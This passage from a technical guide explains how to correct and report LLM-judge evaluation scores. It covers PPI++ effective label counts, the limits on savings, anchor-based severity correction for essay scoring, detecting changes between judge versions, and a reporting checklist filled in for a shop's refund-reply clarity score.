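The gain from PPI++ can be expressed as a number of extra human labels. If $n$ of $N$ replies have labels, and $\rho$ is now the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's, the labels are worth

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 - \rho^2\left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)}$$

In the example, $\rho^2$ is 0.46, so the 200 labels combined with the judge give about the same precision as 317 labels alone. Arawjo suggests using a judge only if $\rho^2$ is at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6. The judge adds almost nothing when $\rho^2$ is below 0.2, or a kappa of about 0.4.

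Even if the judge scored infinitely many replies, it could increase the effective number of human labels by a factor of at most $1/(1-\rho^2)$. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can exceed this limit for yes-or-no scores, given random samples and no further information about the individual answers. They also prove that $\rho^2$ can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the evaluated model's own score. In that case, the judge can at most double the effective number of human labels.

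This is easiest to see with a very good assistant. Suppose 950 of 1,000 replies are clear, and the judge agrees with people on 95%, so it makes 50 errors. It then makes as many errors as there are unclear replies to find. How much it helps depends on which errors it makes:

| The judge's 50 errors | $\rho^2$ | Value of each human label |
|---|---|---|
| 50 false passes (it passes everything) | none | 1.0 |
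| 25 false passes and 25 false fails | 0.22 | 1.3 |
| 50 false fails | 0.47 | 1.9 |

The limit therefore matters more as the assistant improves. A judge with 95% agreement could save many labels on an assistant that is clear half the time, but few on this one.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the possible savings on MT-Bench and on MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions. The factor stayed below two except when the strongest models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the factor somewhat, but it remained below two for the best models.

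The proof assumes that judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, which isn't always true. For example, recognising an unclear explanation may be much easier than always writing clear ones. If the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the errors that the evaluated model makes, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$, so with a judge that makes a quarter as many errors, each label could be worth up to eight. The judges in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and better ones may achieve gains this large on some tasks. The shop can find the gain from its own judge by calculating $1/(1-\rho^2)$ on its labelled sample, which takes only a minute.

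### Severity and anchor answers

For scores on a scale, the largest correction is often for severity, or how harshly a judge scores, which differed by up to 219 points among Sunkavalli's twelve essay judges. The simplest correction is to have people score some of the essays, called anchors, and subtract the average difference on those essays (judge minus human) from all the judge's scores. For the average score, this is practically the same as PPI.

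Without any correction, the judges' typical (RMS) error on other essays was 191 points on the scale from 0 to 1,000. This is how much the anchors helped, on average over the judges:

| Correction | Anchor essays | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 191 points |
| Subtract the average difference | 10 | 167 points |
| Subtract the average difference | 30 | 162 points |
| Subtract the average difference | 100 | 160 points |
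| Also match the spread of the human scores | 100 | 154 points |

The first ten essays bring most of the gain, and the next ninety add only 7 points. The remaining error comes from the judges disagreeing with people about particular essays, which a constant offset can't remove.

A few anchors are enough for the shop to improve individual scores, but it needs many more than ten to publish an average. The figures above fit the formula $159\sqrt{1 + 1/n}$, where 159 points is the error that remains on a single essay and $n$ is the number of anchors. Averaging over many essays mostly cancels the single-essay error but not the error in the offset, which affects every score equally. The offset has a standard error of about 50 points with 10 anchors and about 16 with 100.

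A constant offset may also be the wrong correction. On two of the four sets of English essays that Sunkavalli checked, the judges scored weak essays relatively high and strong ones relatively low. The third set showed no such pattern, and the fourth showed the reverse. Where the pattern exists, applying one offset to all systems leaves the best system's score too low and the worst system's too high.

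Errors that remain after correction are more serious when scores are compared with a cutoff. At the pass mark of 600 points, a correction based on 100 anchors reduced the share of Brazilian essays that Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed from 56% to 10%. But the corrected scores wrongly passed 16%, so 26% of the decisions were still wrong. The human scores contain errors too, and only one was available per essay, so some of the decisions counted as wrong may have been reasonable. Still, Sunkavalli concludes that no judge in the study was fit to make pass-or-fail decisions without help.

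The 26% also shows that correcting the average score doesn't correct the pass rate. Since false passes exceed false fails by 6 percentage points, the reported pass rate would be 6 percentage points too high. To publish a pass rate, the shop has to apply PPI or the sensitivity and specificity formula to the pass-or-fail decisions.

### When the judge model changes

A correction applies only to the version of the judge whose error was measured. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer judge models, and the average score changed significantly in all five. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered it by 133 points, and moving from Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. The other three changes were −71, +45 and −19 points. Even within the Claude Sonnet line, one update made the judge more lenient and the next made it harsher.

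If the shop changed versions between two monthly reports, its assistant could seem to get much worse even though it hadn't changed. Measuring each version on 100 anchor essays removed almost all of the false 133-point drop. The remaining error averaged 0.1 points and was within 13 points in 95% of trials.

The shop can detect such changes without new human labels by having the old and new versions of the judge score the same replies and testing whether the average difference is zero. In the essay study, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays. The judge's agreement with people, measured by kappa, also changed in most cases, but a change in kappa doesn't show whether the judge has become harsher or more lenient.

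This comparison requires the old version to still be available. During the study, the provider withdrew Claude Sonnet 4 from Sunkavalli's account, so the model couldn't score the English essays. The shop should therefore store the old judge's scores for its anchor replies along with the human scores.

### What to report

*LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) proposes 45 questions for anyone who evaluates with an LLM judge. Its five cards cover the context, the criteria, the trials that led to the final judge, the judge itself, and the evidence that its scores are valid. The cards are good at exposing details that reports often leave out, such as when evaluators used a hosted model, which prompts they tried and rejected, and who might be harmed by a wrong result. But none of the questions calls for a corrected score or a confidence interval. Fiedler and Arawjo both provide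 checklists that do.

Here is a list that draws on all three, filled in for the shop's clarity score with the numbers from the PPI example:

| Item | What the shop would report |
|---|---|
| Claim | the share of refund replies that a customer who hasn't read the policy could understand |
| Use | choosing what to improve in the assistant, not deciding individual refunds |
| Judge | exact model version, dates of use, temperature and full prompt |
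| Trials | the other models and prompts tried, with their results on separate replies |
| Scoring | one call per reply, and what happened to replies the judge couldn't assess |
| Human labels | 200 replies drawn at random from the 1,000, who labelled them, and how well the labellers agreed |
| Judge's errors | sensitivity 90% (131 of 146) and specificity 80% (43 of 54) |
| Agreement | kappa 0.68, squared correlation 0.46 |
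| Result | 70.0% according to the judge, 72.3% ± 4.9 points after correction with PPI++ |
| What the interval covers | chance in which replies the shop drew and labelled, but not a new judge version or different customers |
| Comparisons | separate labels and error rates for each assistant, and the difference in $J$ with its interval |
| Limits | types of refund case with too few labels for a separate figure |
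| Maintenance | the anchor replies, and when the shop will score them again |
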